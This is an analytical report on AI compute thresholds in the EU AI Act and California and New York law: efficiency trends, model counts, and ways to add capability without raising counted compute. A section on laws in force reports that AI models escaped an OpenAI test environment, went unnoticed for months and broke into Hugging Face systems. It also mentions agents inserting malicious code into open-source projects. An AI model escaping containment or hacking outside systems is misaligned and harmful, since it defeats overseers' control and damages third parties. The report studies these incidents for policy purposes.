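At the tenfold rate, a model trained three years from now just under the 10^26 line would be as capable as one trained today on nearly 10^29 FLOP, about 200 times the compute of Grok 4. Even at the threefold rate, a developer could by then match today's 10^26 models while staying below both the EU and American thresholds. Under MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24, developers could match today's 10^26 models after two years at the tenfold rate and a little over four at the threefold rate.

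*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that a threshold would probably fail eventually even if governments kept lowering it, for instance if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The table's rates may be too high, because they assume that efficiency improves with time alone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more at larger scale: the move from older recurrent networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the rebalancing of parameters and tokens after Chinchilla. If so, the measured rates partly reflect growth in training compute, and a developer that stayed at 10^26 operations would improve more slowly than the table suggests.

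The evidence for this is thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23. Epoch AI says better training data, which may depend less on scale, is another major cause of progress, and points out that capabilities kept rising over the past year without much growth in training compute. I would not put much weight on any single row of the table, but a fixed threshold would still correspond to roughly the same capability after three years only at the slowest rates.

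### Two critiques from 2024

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain, and was changing too fast, to support a fixed threshold. She pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other figure, and that no deployed model had yet reached the US threshold. Small models were also beating much larger ones, with Llama 3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B and Aya 23 8B outperforming BLOOM 176B.

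Hooker's point about deployed models became outdated in February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The complaint about justification still stands. Later data support Hooker's view of the link between compute and performance for smaller models, where Mertens and colleagues find that methods matter a great deal. The data don't support it for the frontier up to early 2025, where compute accounted for most of the progress. Hooker's examples also compare parameter counts, so they are more direct evidence against a parameter threshold than a compute threshold.

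Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued the same year in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a threshold gives AI companies one more reason to cut compute, which they already want to do because it is a cost. Rules for large banks, by contrast, work against the banks' desire to grow. Ball expected regulators to have two bad options: raise the threshold to keep up with the frontier, and smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities unregulated, or leave it at 10^26, and it would come to cover much of the industry.

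Ball was right that companies would find large savings in compute, as GPT-5 shows. But the leading companies have mostly used those savings to build more ambitious models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball accepted a threshold as a temporary way to get a few big companies talking to the government, but not as a basis for rules that impose real costs.

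Ball later co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits whose dozens of co-authors do not all endorse every claim. The paper defines frontier systems by performance, as those no more than a year behind the best. It uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy becoming unreliable, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model now matter more than they did.

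### How many models each line catches

Efficiency gains let capable models stay under a fixed compute threshold, while growing budgets push more models over it. Epoch AI counted two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023 alone. By May 2025 the total was at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts the same for the higher lines. It projects the total compute available for training and divides it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. From about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025, the forecast for the end of 2028 is:

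| Line | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP (US) | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

The number of models added each year also grows, so a regulator that could keep up for the first few years might not keep up for the next few. Epoch AI used a similar method, starting from the likely size of the largest training run. It projected about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and roughly 30 by 2027, with scenarios for 2027 ranging from 10 to 80.

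So far the known count is well below the forecast, at three in the figures CSIS took from Epoch AI in May 2026. Growth may have been slower than expected, or companies may have stopped publishing the information needed to count.

Counts of models above the threshold are uncertain. An Epoch AI list from around mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but later CSIS figures include only about 18, presumably because they leave out more of the doubtful cases. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and named another 22 models that might belong on the list. For many closed models, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. An outside body using such estimates couldn't tell whether a model near the threshold had crossed it. Those models also can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because their compute was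 estimated on the assumption that it does.

In 2024, Clark predicted that the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold would cover far more companies than its drafters expected, because a training run of that size cost only about $10 million. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve companies, including Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. These figures fit Clark's prediction better than Hooker's expectation that the threshold would affect only a handful of models, although nobody knows how many companies the drafters expected it to cover.

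Kumar and Manning find that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch a fairly stable number of models each year. Hooker proposes a similar threshold, set at a percentile of each year's releases and combined with an index of several measures of risk. But a threshold that rises with the largest runs also exempts more of the small, efficient models, and a developer's duties would depend on what its competitors had trained.

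### From many models to one

Correlations across hundreds of models can mislead a regulator who has to decide about one. Mertens and colleagues find that, even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much performance out of their compute as those at the 10th. If that spread follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and applies equally at every size, it implies the following odds:

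| Difference in compute between two models | Chance that the larger one scores higher |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 63% |
| 10-fold | 87% |
| 100-fold | 99% |

Compute can therefore separate a frontier model from a university project with near certainty, but it is a poor guide to which of two models just either side of a regulatory threshold is more capable. The true odds of ranking two models correctly may be better near the frontier than this estimate, because most of the 809 models were far smaller and some of the spread reflects specialisation.

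Specialisation is a reason for caution because the laws address dangers from particular abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen. On a test of hard mathematics, the efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold on the broader exam. Skill in biology or hacking could vary as widely. Brundage and colleagues warn that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area even if it scores poorly on general benchmarks.

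A more capable model isn't always more harmful either. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 unprompted samples from Chinchilla and found a negligible difference in toxicity from Gopher's, even though Chinchilla scored much higher on tests. Toxic text is, however, far less serious than a catastrophe.

Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for how efficiently the developer used them. This would correct for average industry-wide progress, if researchers could agree on the rate. Correcting for a single model's efficiency is harder, because an outsider would have to test the model to measure this, and the test results would already be a better guide to its risk than the adjusted figure.

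## Technical experiments: getting more capability from the same counted size

A developer can make a model more capable while adding little or nothing to the number a law counts. It can train the model further after the main run, use an existing model to improve it, or use more computation when a customer asks a question. The table shows how these methods affect three possible counts: total parameters, the compute of the latest training run alone, and the compute of all training stages combined.

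| Method | Parameters | Latest run only | All stages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | No change | A small figure | Usually a slight rise |
| Distillation from a stronger model | Often fewer | Student's training only | Student's training only |
| Enlarging a trained model | More | Enlargement stage only | Both stages, still less than starting afresh |
| More computation per answer | No change | No change | No change |
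| Several models in one product | No change for any one model | No change | No change |

Developers adopted these methods for commercial reasons, so finding one of them in a model doesn't prove that its developer was evading a threshold. Researchers published DistilBERT, an early distilled model, in 2019, four years before President Biden's executive order. Companies distil to cut running costs, as Epoch AI points out, and would continue to do so without any thresholds.

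Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose legal fixes for most of these gaps. Their estimates of how much compute each method saves are rough, and they concede that the underlying experiments were run for other purposes.

### Further training of an existing model

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning adjust weights that the main run has already trained. The number of parameters stays the same, so a rule based on parameter count does not cover the change.

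The best-known case is OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI compares it with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. The reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pre-training would hardly have raised the scores.

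OpenAI has not published the compute figures or confirmed the starting model. o1 also spends more computation on each answer, so the gain can't all be due to training.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 10% to 71% in 8,000 steps. This training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, and brought the total from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU threshold.

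The obvious fix is to add up the compute from all training stages, as the EU, California and New York have done, but this has a limited effect. If reinforcement learning adds 10% to a run, the total crosses the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if the original run used between about 9.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A model that began at 5 × 10^25 FLOP ends at 5.5 × 10^25, well below the threshold, even if its science score has risen by 29 points.

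Pistillo and Villalobos would count less than the states do. Most fine-tuning takes under 1% of pre-training compute, and some of it serves to make the model follow instructions or behave safely. They therefore propose counting further training only once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. The figure comes from Chinchilla's scaling law. A model's prediction error varies by about 1% by chance, so a fall of 2% is the smallest that one can be confident is real, and achieving it takes

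0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%.

The calculation treats further training as if it were more pre-training, but the experiments above suggest that it isn't. O1's reasoning training came to under 10%, so it would have been exempt. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improves performance for 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Counting all training compute seems the better rule. Its main drawback is record-keeping, which is a minor burden for a company that can afford a run of this size, though it also counts safety training towards the total.

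Even the full sum leaves out some of the compute used to develop a model. Reinforcement learning often depends on a reward model, a separate model that grades the answers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers leave out the compute used to train reward models.

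The sum should become more informative as later stages take a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. That pace can't have lasted, because a stage that began at 10% of pre-training would have caught up with pre-training within a few months.

### When another company does the further training

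Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and company B trains it further with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the result looks like a frontier model under California's SB 53. But the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the statute (as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack) defines as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. Neither company did that alone, so if the law is read literally, neither has those duties for this model.

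New York's amended act, in the State Senate's text, has the same definition. A court could read it differently, because the definition refers back to a paragraph that adds up every stage. Company B would then owe the reports. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

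The literal reading protects small firms. A start-up that spends a few days fine-tuning a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has used a tiny fraction of the threshold and has nothing to report. If the original training counted towards its total, it would have to file the same reports as a frontier developer while knowing little about how the model had been trained. Such adaptation is very common. In late 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, by Pistillo and Villalobos' count.

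The European Commission deals with this by treating a company that modifies somebody else's model as its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Company B added half as much compute as company A used, so B would become the provider and the start-up would not. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. That much compute would cost about $3.5 million at Clark's 2024 prices.

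Modifiers also have lighter duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they need to document only their changes and the new training data, and the threshold is set high to spare most companies that build on existing models. But if the original model carries systemic risk, a modifier above the threshold must also assess and reduce that risk.

The one-third threshold is generous. If an outside company had carried out R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which used one-fifth of the original training compute, it would have fallen below the threshold, even though the model's mathematics score rose from 10% to 71%. The Commission has some discretion, because the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. It expects few modifications to qualify at present.

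### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model. Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next. The teacher can supply its scores for every possible next token, including the ones that were nearly as good, so the student learns more from each example. Developers also use a looser version, in which the student trains on text the teacher has written.

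DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, Meta similarly used a larger model, Behemoth, to teach the small and medium Llama 4 models. Rules based on parameters or compute don't count what the student gains from its teacher, because the teacher's size and training belong to another model.

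Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation reduces compute by up to a factor of ten, which is probably too high for a typical case. Several of their examples compare the sizes of the teacher and student models, which doesn't show that the student is equally capable. In the one experiment where they plot performance against compute, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

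How much of this a law covers depends on which operations it counts. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, generates 5 trillion tokens of text, and its developer uses that text to train a student model with 20 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes six.

| Computation | FLOP | EU guidelines | California and New York |
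|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^23 | Counted | Counted |
| Teacher writes the text | 4 × 10^24 | Counted, unless the text is public | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10^25 | Not counted | Not mentioned |

The EU total is 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, under half the threshold. If the teacher's training counted, the total would be about 4.1 × 10^25, four times the threshold.

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate text that the developer then discards. If a developer keeps the best 10 of 100 samples, it must count the compute used to produce all 100. That makes sense, since selection is part of what makes the data good, but it means developers must track a lot of output that they never use for training. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, though it calls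 this an extreme case.

Another passage of the guidelines seems to conflict with the rule against counting the teacher. It treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and gives distillation as an example of why separate models are hard to tell apart. A company's own distilled student might therefore share the teacher's obligations, regardless of the student's own compute. The rule would then matter mainly for students of other companies' models. The Commission doesn't spell this out, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

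In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the lawyer Zach Harned raises the case of a teacher that its developer never sells in the EU. The Act applies to models placed on the market, so the teacher might fall outside it along with the student. The Commission's later guidelines narrow this gap somewhat, because they treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product. It remains unclear whether training a student is such a process. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model above the threshold, even if the model stays in-house, but the student still isn't a frontier model.

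Before the March 2026 amendments removed it, New York's distillation clause covered any student of a frontier model if the student's compute cost more than $5 million, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. At Clark's prices, $5 million buys about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the student in the example would cost around $620,000, so the clause would not have covered it even if its teacher were well above the threshold.

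The definition was also narrow in other ways. It covered only "supervised" learning, in which a model imitates given answers, and only students smaller than the teacher but with "similar or equivalent capabilities", according to the New York State Senate. Reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge would arguably have fallen outside it, as would a student that matched its teacher only at biology.

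The clause would have placed little burden on small firms, because the act's duties applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute. A start-up distilling a rival's model would have had no duties under the act, so the clause would mainly have affected large companies' own smaller models.

Pistillo and Villalobos offer two broader fixes, one of which would cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold. This would account for the capability a student inherits, but it would also cover weak students, including a model small enough to run on a phone. A developer training a student on a competitor's outputs also may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher. A minimum cost like New York's would exclude the trivial cases, but it would also exempt cheap students that are nearly as good as their teachers.

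Their other fix lowers the threshold tenfold for models made by distillation, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. They counted fewer than 20 organisations above the first figure and fewer than 40 above the second at the end of 2024. But distillation is now so common among leading developers that the lower threshold could become the usual one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's existing threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and governments wanted.

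The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that lawmakers should penalise harmful conduct, such as abusive extraction from another company's model, rather than distillation itself. This would address theft, but it would not cover a company that distils its own model, and the resulting student model may be just as dangerous.

### Reusing and enlarging trained weights

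A developer can also build a larger model around a smaller trained one by copying the trained parameters into part of the new network, filling in the rest, and continuing training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch.

One such method, LiGO, learns to map the small model's weights onto the larger network. Starting from models half the size, it reduced the compute needed to train BERT-Base by 44.7% and GPT2-Medium by 22.5%. The savings range from 20% to 76% across the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collect. In one study, training the enlarged model took about half the usual compute, and training the small one took only another 1%.

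The extra size counts under a parameter rule. A compute rule that covers only the latest training run misses the first stage. Adding up the stages fixes this, but even the full total is lower than it would have been for training from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower threshold for enlarged models, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings.

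This correction looks hard to justify. A saving from enlargement is a gain in algorithmic efficiency like any other, and legislators who corrected for it would have to explain why they ignored better data or a better optimiser. The correction would also often be smaller than the error in the count. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so if a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. BERT and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards, so the savings may not carry over to frontier models.

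Savings have been larger in reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a new agent learns a task with help from agents that have already mastered it. In one experiment, a kickstarted agent needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and went on to beat that agent's final performance by 42.2%. "Reincarnation" reuses earlier agents in a similar way. It reportedly took 10 to 15 times less compute to match the previous agent, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it. These agents were trained on games and similar tasks, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

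Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights. If the models have the same design, the result has no more parameters than any one of them. EU developers must add up the compute of all the models they merge. The total is easy to calculate when one company trained them all, but a hobbyist merging several downloaded models may have to estimate figures that nobody has published.

### More computation per answer

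A developer or user can improve a trained model's results during inference, when the model is run, by letting it reason longer or by having it attempt a problem many times and picking the best attempt. Neither method changes the weights, so rules based on parameter count or training compute don't account for the improvement.

On one mathematics benchmark, giving a model ten times as many attempts helped about as much as using five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that in most areas, 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can substitute for about 100 times the training compute, after which the gains usually level off. In mathematics and coding, the gains continue further, perhaps because wrong answers are easier to detect and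 discard.

Their repair is to convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total. They take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, whose normal inference they put at about 10^11 operations. A thousandfold increase, to 10^14, would count as a hundredfold increase in training and raise the model's official total to 10^26. (Their text gives 10^15, which would be a ten-thousandfold increase.)

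The baseline is a problem because, for a model of that size, 10^11 operations produce roughly one token, while an ordinary answer of a thousand tokens takes about 10^14. Lawmakers would have to set the length of a normal answer before they could define excessive computation.

The rule would also be hard to apply in advance. A developer knows how much computation it will use for training, but its customers decide how long to run the model. One customer may use a thousand times as much computation as another, so the same weights could exceed the threshold for only one of them. If the developer had to count the highest possible use, nearly every capable model with open weights might be covered, including those of small firms.

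Pistillo and Villalobos point out that heavy inference makes every answer more expensive, which limits how much capability it can add in practice at the same counted size. The expense constrains a product with millions of users much more than it constrains someone who needs one good answer to a dangerous question.

Tools raise a similar difficulty. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's o3 performs significantly better with tools, and cites Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, as an example of software that makes a model far more useful without more training. Testing a model with generous inference and the tools its users will have would capture both effects, which a formula for converting them into FLOP probably wouldn't do.

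### Several models in one product

Language models often give better answers when shown another model's attempt, even a weaker model's. A system called Mixture of Agents uses this effect by passing a question through several models that build on one another's replies. Harned describes a 2024 experiment in which six openly available models combined this way beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 and cost less to run.

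AlpacaEval uses an automated judge to imitate human preferences between answers, so a win doesn't show that the combination was better at designing a weapon or breaking into a computer. The combination also didn't beat a model above the American threshold, because no released model had reached 10^26 FLOP yet. But the experiment does show that a product can outperform each of its components without anyone training a new model.

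Rules that count each model's parameters or compute separately miss this. The EU's rule on merging doesn't clearly help, because it concerns combined weights and these models exchange only text. A legislature could add up the compute of every model in a product. Six models of 2 × 10^25 FLOP each would then total 1.2 × 10^26, and a small company offering customers a choice among them might be classed as a frontier developer. The sum would also overstate the product's ability, since the six models have largely learned the same things.

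### Training spread over many sites

Some rules count the capacity of data centres as well as the compute of a model. Harned notes that Executive Order 14110 applied its threshold for large clusters to single data centres. A developer that splits one training run among several smaller centres may use the same total compute without any site reaching the threshold. The model's total compute doesn't change, so a rule like California's still applies to it.

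The same problem affects proposals that cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. Dean Ball observes in Hyperdimensional that if each company looks only at its own sites, none may see a run large enough to check. Developers have ordinary reasons to spread training out. Five sites drawing two gigawatts each are easier to supply with electricity than one drawing ten, and universities could pool the few hundred chips each owns.

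Ball, writing soon after o1's release, thought that training a model across thousands of sites was conceivable but far from certain. The machines have to exchange updates to the weights constantly, and the speed of light in fibre limits how fast those updates can travel over long distances.

SB 1047 kept the executive order's capacity figure but dropped the requirement that a single data centre reach it. A rule could go further and add up each customer's use across providers. Cloud companies would then have to report their customers' activity to a common body, including the activity of many small customers whose individual rentals are far below the threshold.

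## What happened under the laws in force

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act were the only measures compared earlier that were in force during 2026. An accident at OpenAI tested both about seven months after California's law took effect.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

During an internal evaluation at OpenAI in late July 2026, two models escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

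OpenAI told the public about the break-in, but California's SB 53 did not require it to. State officials said the event fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

SB 53 sets a threshold for harm as well as its better-known compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer has to report an event only if both are met.

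### Which test failed

Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The statute lists four kinds of incident.

| What developers must report | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, causing death or injury | No known injury |
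| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage) | Nothing known on that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to bring out that behaviour | Open to argument |

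The intrusion was an unsupervised cyberattack, which is a kind of event included in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but it was far too small to qualify. Only the rule on deception could plausibly have covered it. Constantin writes that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the hack, which raises the question of how they went unnoticed. But going unnoticed isn't necessarily deception, and the state would also have needed evidence that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

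All four kinds of incident involve a frontier model, so the compute threshold would have mattered if the definition of harm had not already ruled the case out. That definition is enough to explain the state's answer. The compute threshold may also have excluded the two models, but outsiders can't tell whether they had passed 10^26 FLOP because OpenAI seldom publishes training totals.

The state has since reviewed the law. A summary of that review, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists proposed changes but does not identify the test that failed.

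Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report the break-in, the public might not have learned of it. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers may therefore have filed reports even though none have been published.

### What California may change

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

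The part about training would close a gap in the statute, which defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the model escapes when training is 60% complete. Training has used 9 × 10^25 FLOP by then, so on a literal reading the model isn't a frontier model yet, even though its developer became a frontier developer when it started the run.

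OpenAI's definition of an incident would probably cover the Hugging Face case, but it leaves out similar failures. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI, mentions AI agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Open-source code is public, so such an attack need not compromise anything confidential. GovAI recommends making developers report near misses as well, and requiring independent investigations of the serious ones. That would produce more evidence, but officials would have to sort through many more reports, and the rules would need to define "near miss".

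Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said it was a mistake to choose SB 53, the narrower law. He has a good case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such events included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had asked for. But the final version of SB 1047 also applied only above 10^26 FLOP, so if the two OpenAI models were below that line, it would not have covered them either.

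Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The review that followed recommended wider incident reporting, state power to order an emergency shutdown, baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

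Taken literally, "all AI companies" would give every developer the baseline duties, which would remove the reason to stay below 10^26. It would also end the exemption for thousands of harmless developers. The legislature would probably have to bring back some measure of size to decide how much testing each company must do.

The California Department of Technology's yearly review covers the size thresholds but not the definition of a critical safety incident, which decided the Hugging Face case. The department accepted public submissions for its first report only until 1 June 2026, almost two months before the break-in.

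The law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and a developer can apply it before training, but outsiders cannot easily verify it.

### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, and that some of these were at the frontier. Until then, the evidence that a leading model could fall below the threshold had come largely from outsiders' estimates.

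If Anthropic used California's counting method, those models are not frontier models under the law. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when it released one. It also would not have to report even a fatal loss of control of such a model, because every kind of critical safety incident defined in the law involves a frontier model.

Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer, because "most" implies that at least one of its models passed the line, and its revenue is far above $500 million. It must still publish a safety framework, but the statute requires the framework to cover only its frontier models. Anthropic has long published safety reports on its models anyway, which limits the practical harm. A less careful company could lawfully publish nothing about an equally capable model below the line.

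McCandlish did not give totals for each model, which limits what can be concluded from the disclosure. If a model used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, Anthropic might have stopped short on purpose. A frontier model at 2 × 10^25 would suggest that the line is at least five times too high. Developers also release models in several sizes, so "most" models includes small ones that nobody would expect to reach 10^26. The disclosure is informative because some of the models below the line were at the frontier.

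McCandlish also did not explain how the compute was counted. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with pre-training. If a model used 8 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training and a further 30% of that in reinforcement learning, its total would be 1.04 × 10^26. Anthropic could describe that model as below the threshold by counting only pre-training, while California would treat it as above. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists other choices that would change the figure, such as whether to count synthetic data, failed experiments, or work repeated after a crash.

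### The dispute over a 10^25 line

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. McCandlish's disclosure strengthens the case for this proposal, because the lower threshold would cover any Claude model whose compute falls between the two figures.

The main critic is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump. In October, he wrote that a draft bill by Anthropic, then circulating in Congress, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post, in which Sacks acknowledges that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. He wrote about the subject again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety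 legislation.

The bill's reach depends on whether it limits its duties to large companies, as Anthropic's June proposal does. Neither 24/7 Wall St. nor EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* mentions such a condition. If the duties applied only to companies that exceeded both 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, a start-up could train above 10^25 FLOP without them until its revenue passed $500 million. If 10^25 FLOP were enough by itself, Sacks would have a strong point, since a run of that size cost only about $10 million at Clark's 2024 prices.

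Complying also costs small developers proportionally more, as Sacks argues. If the duties cost $2 million, they would add 20% to the cost of a $10 million training run but only about 2% to the cost of a run that uses 10^26 operations.

EconoTimes puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line of 10^25. But McCandlish disclosed that a frontier Claude model used less than 10^26, which is less than ten times the line and possibly below it, so the EconoTimes figure describes the whole frontier poorly. Both figures can be right, because xAI and perhaps others use far more compute than Anthropic. The more compute varies among equally capable models, the less sense it makes to measure a line's distance from a single frontier.

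Each side has an interest in the outcome. Sacks invests in technology companies and has argued that smaller, focused models put price pressure on the big closed ones. Rules that raised the cost of those smaller models would help Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and can afford a compliance department. Yet Anthropic's proposal would also regulate more of its own models. If Anthropic had wanted only to burden its rivals, it could have left the threshold at 10^26, which exempts many of its own releases.

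A lower line would soon become outdated too. Lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 makes up for one year of efficiency gains at the tenfold rate, and about two years at the threefold rate.

### The EU's presumption in practice

The EU has used a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since its Act became law, but the Act's legal test for systemic risk is capability. Maldonado points out that Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so compute serves as evidence that a model has them.

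A developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model passes the line, or once it learns that the model will. The notification can include arguments against the presumption, which the Commission may reject. As the frontier advances, an ordinary 10^25 model falls further behind it, and the presumption gets easier to argue against. This corrects an outdated threshold one case at a time, but each case takes the company's and the regulator's time. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the line, so this could become a lot of work.

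Companies notify the Commission and argue their case largely out of public view, so it is hard to establish how many developers have tried to rebut the presumption or how many have succeeded.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider benchmark results and the number of users as well as size. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. This power to designate is the best tool in current law for dealing with an efficient but dangerous model, and it gives developers less reason to stop just short of the line. But developers below the line don't have to notify the Commission, so it has to notice the model first. There is no well-known case of the Commission using this power.

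Maldonado notes that the Act also names algorithmic and hardware efficiency as reasons for the Commission to amend the threshold itself.

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest public example of the European rules in use. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this incident to be reported but may not require reports of future ones.

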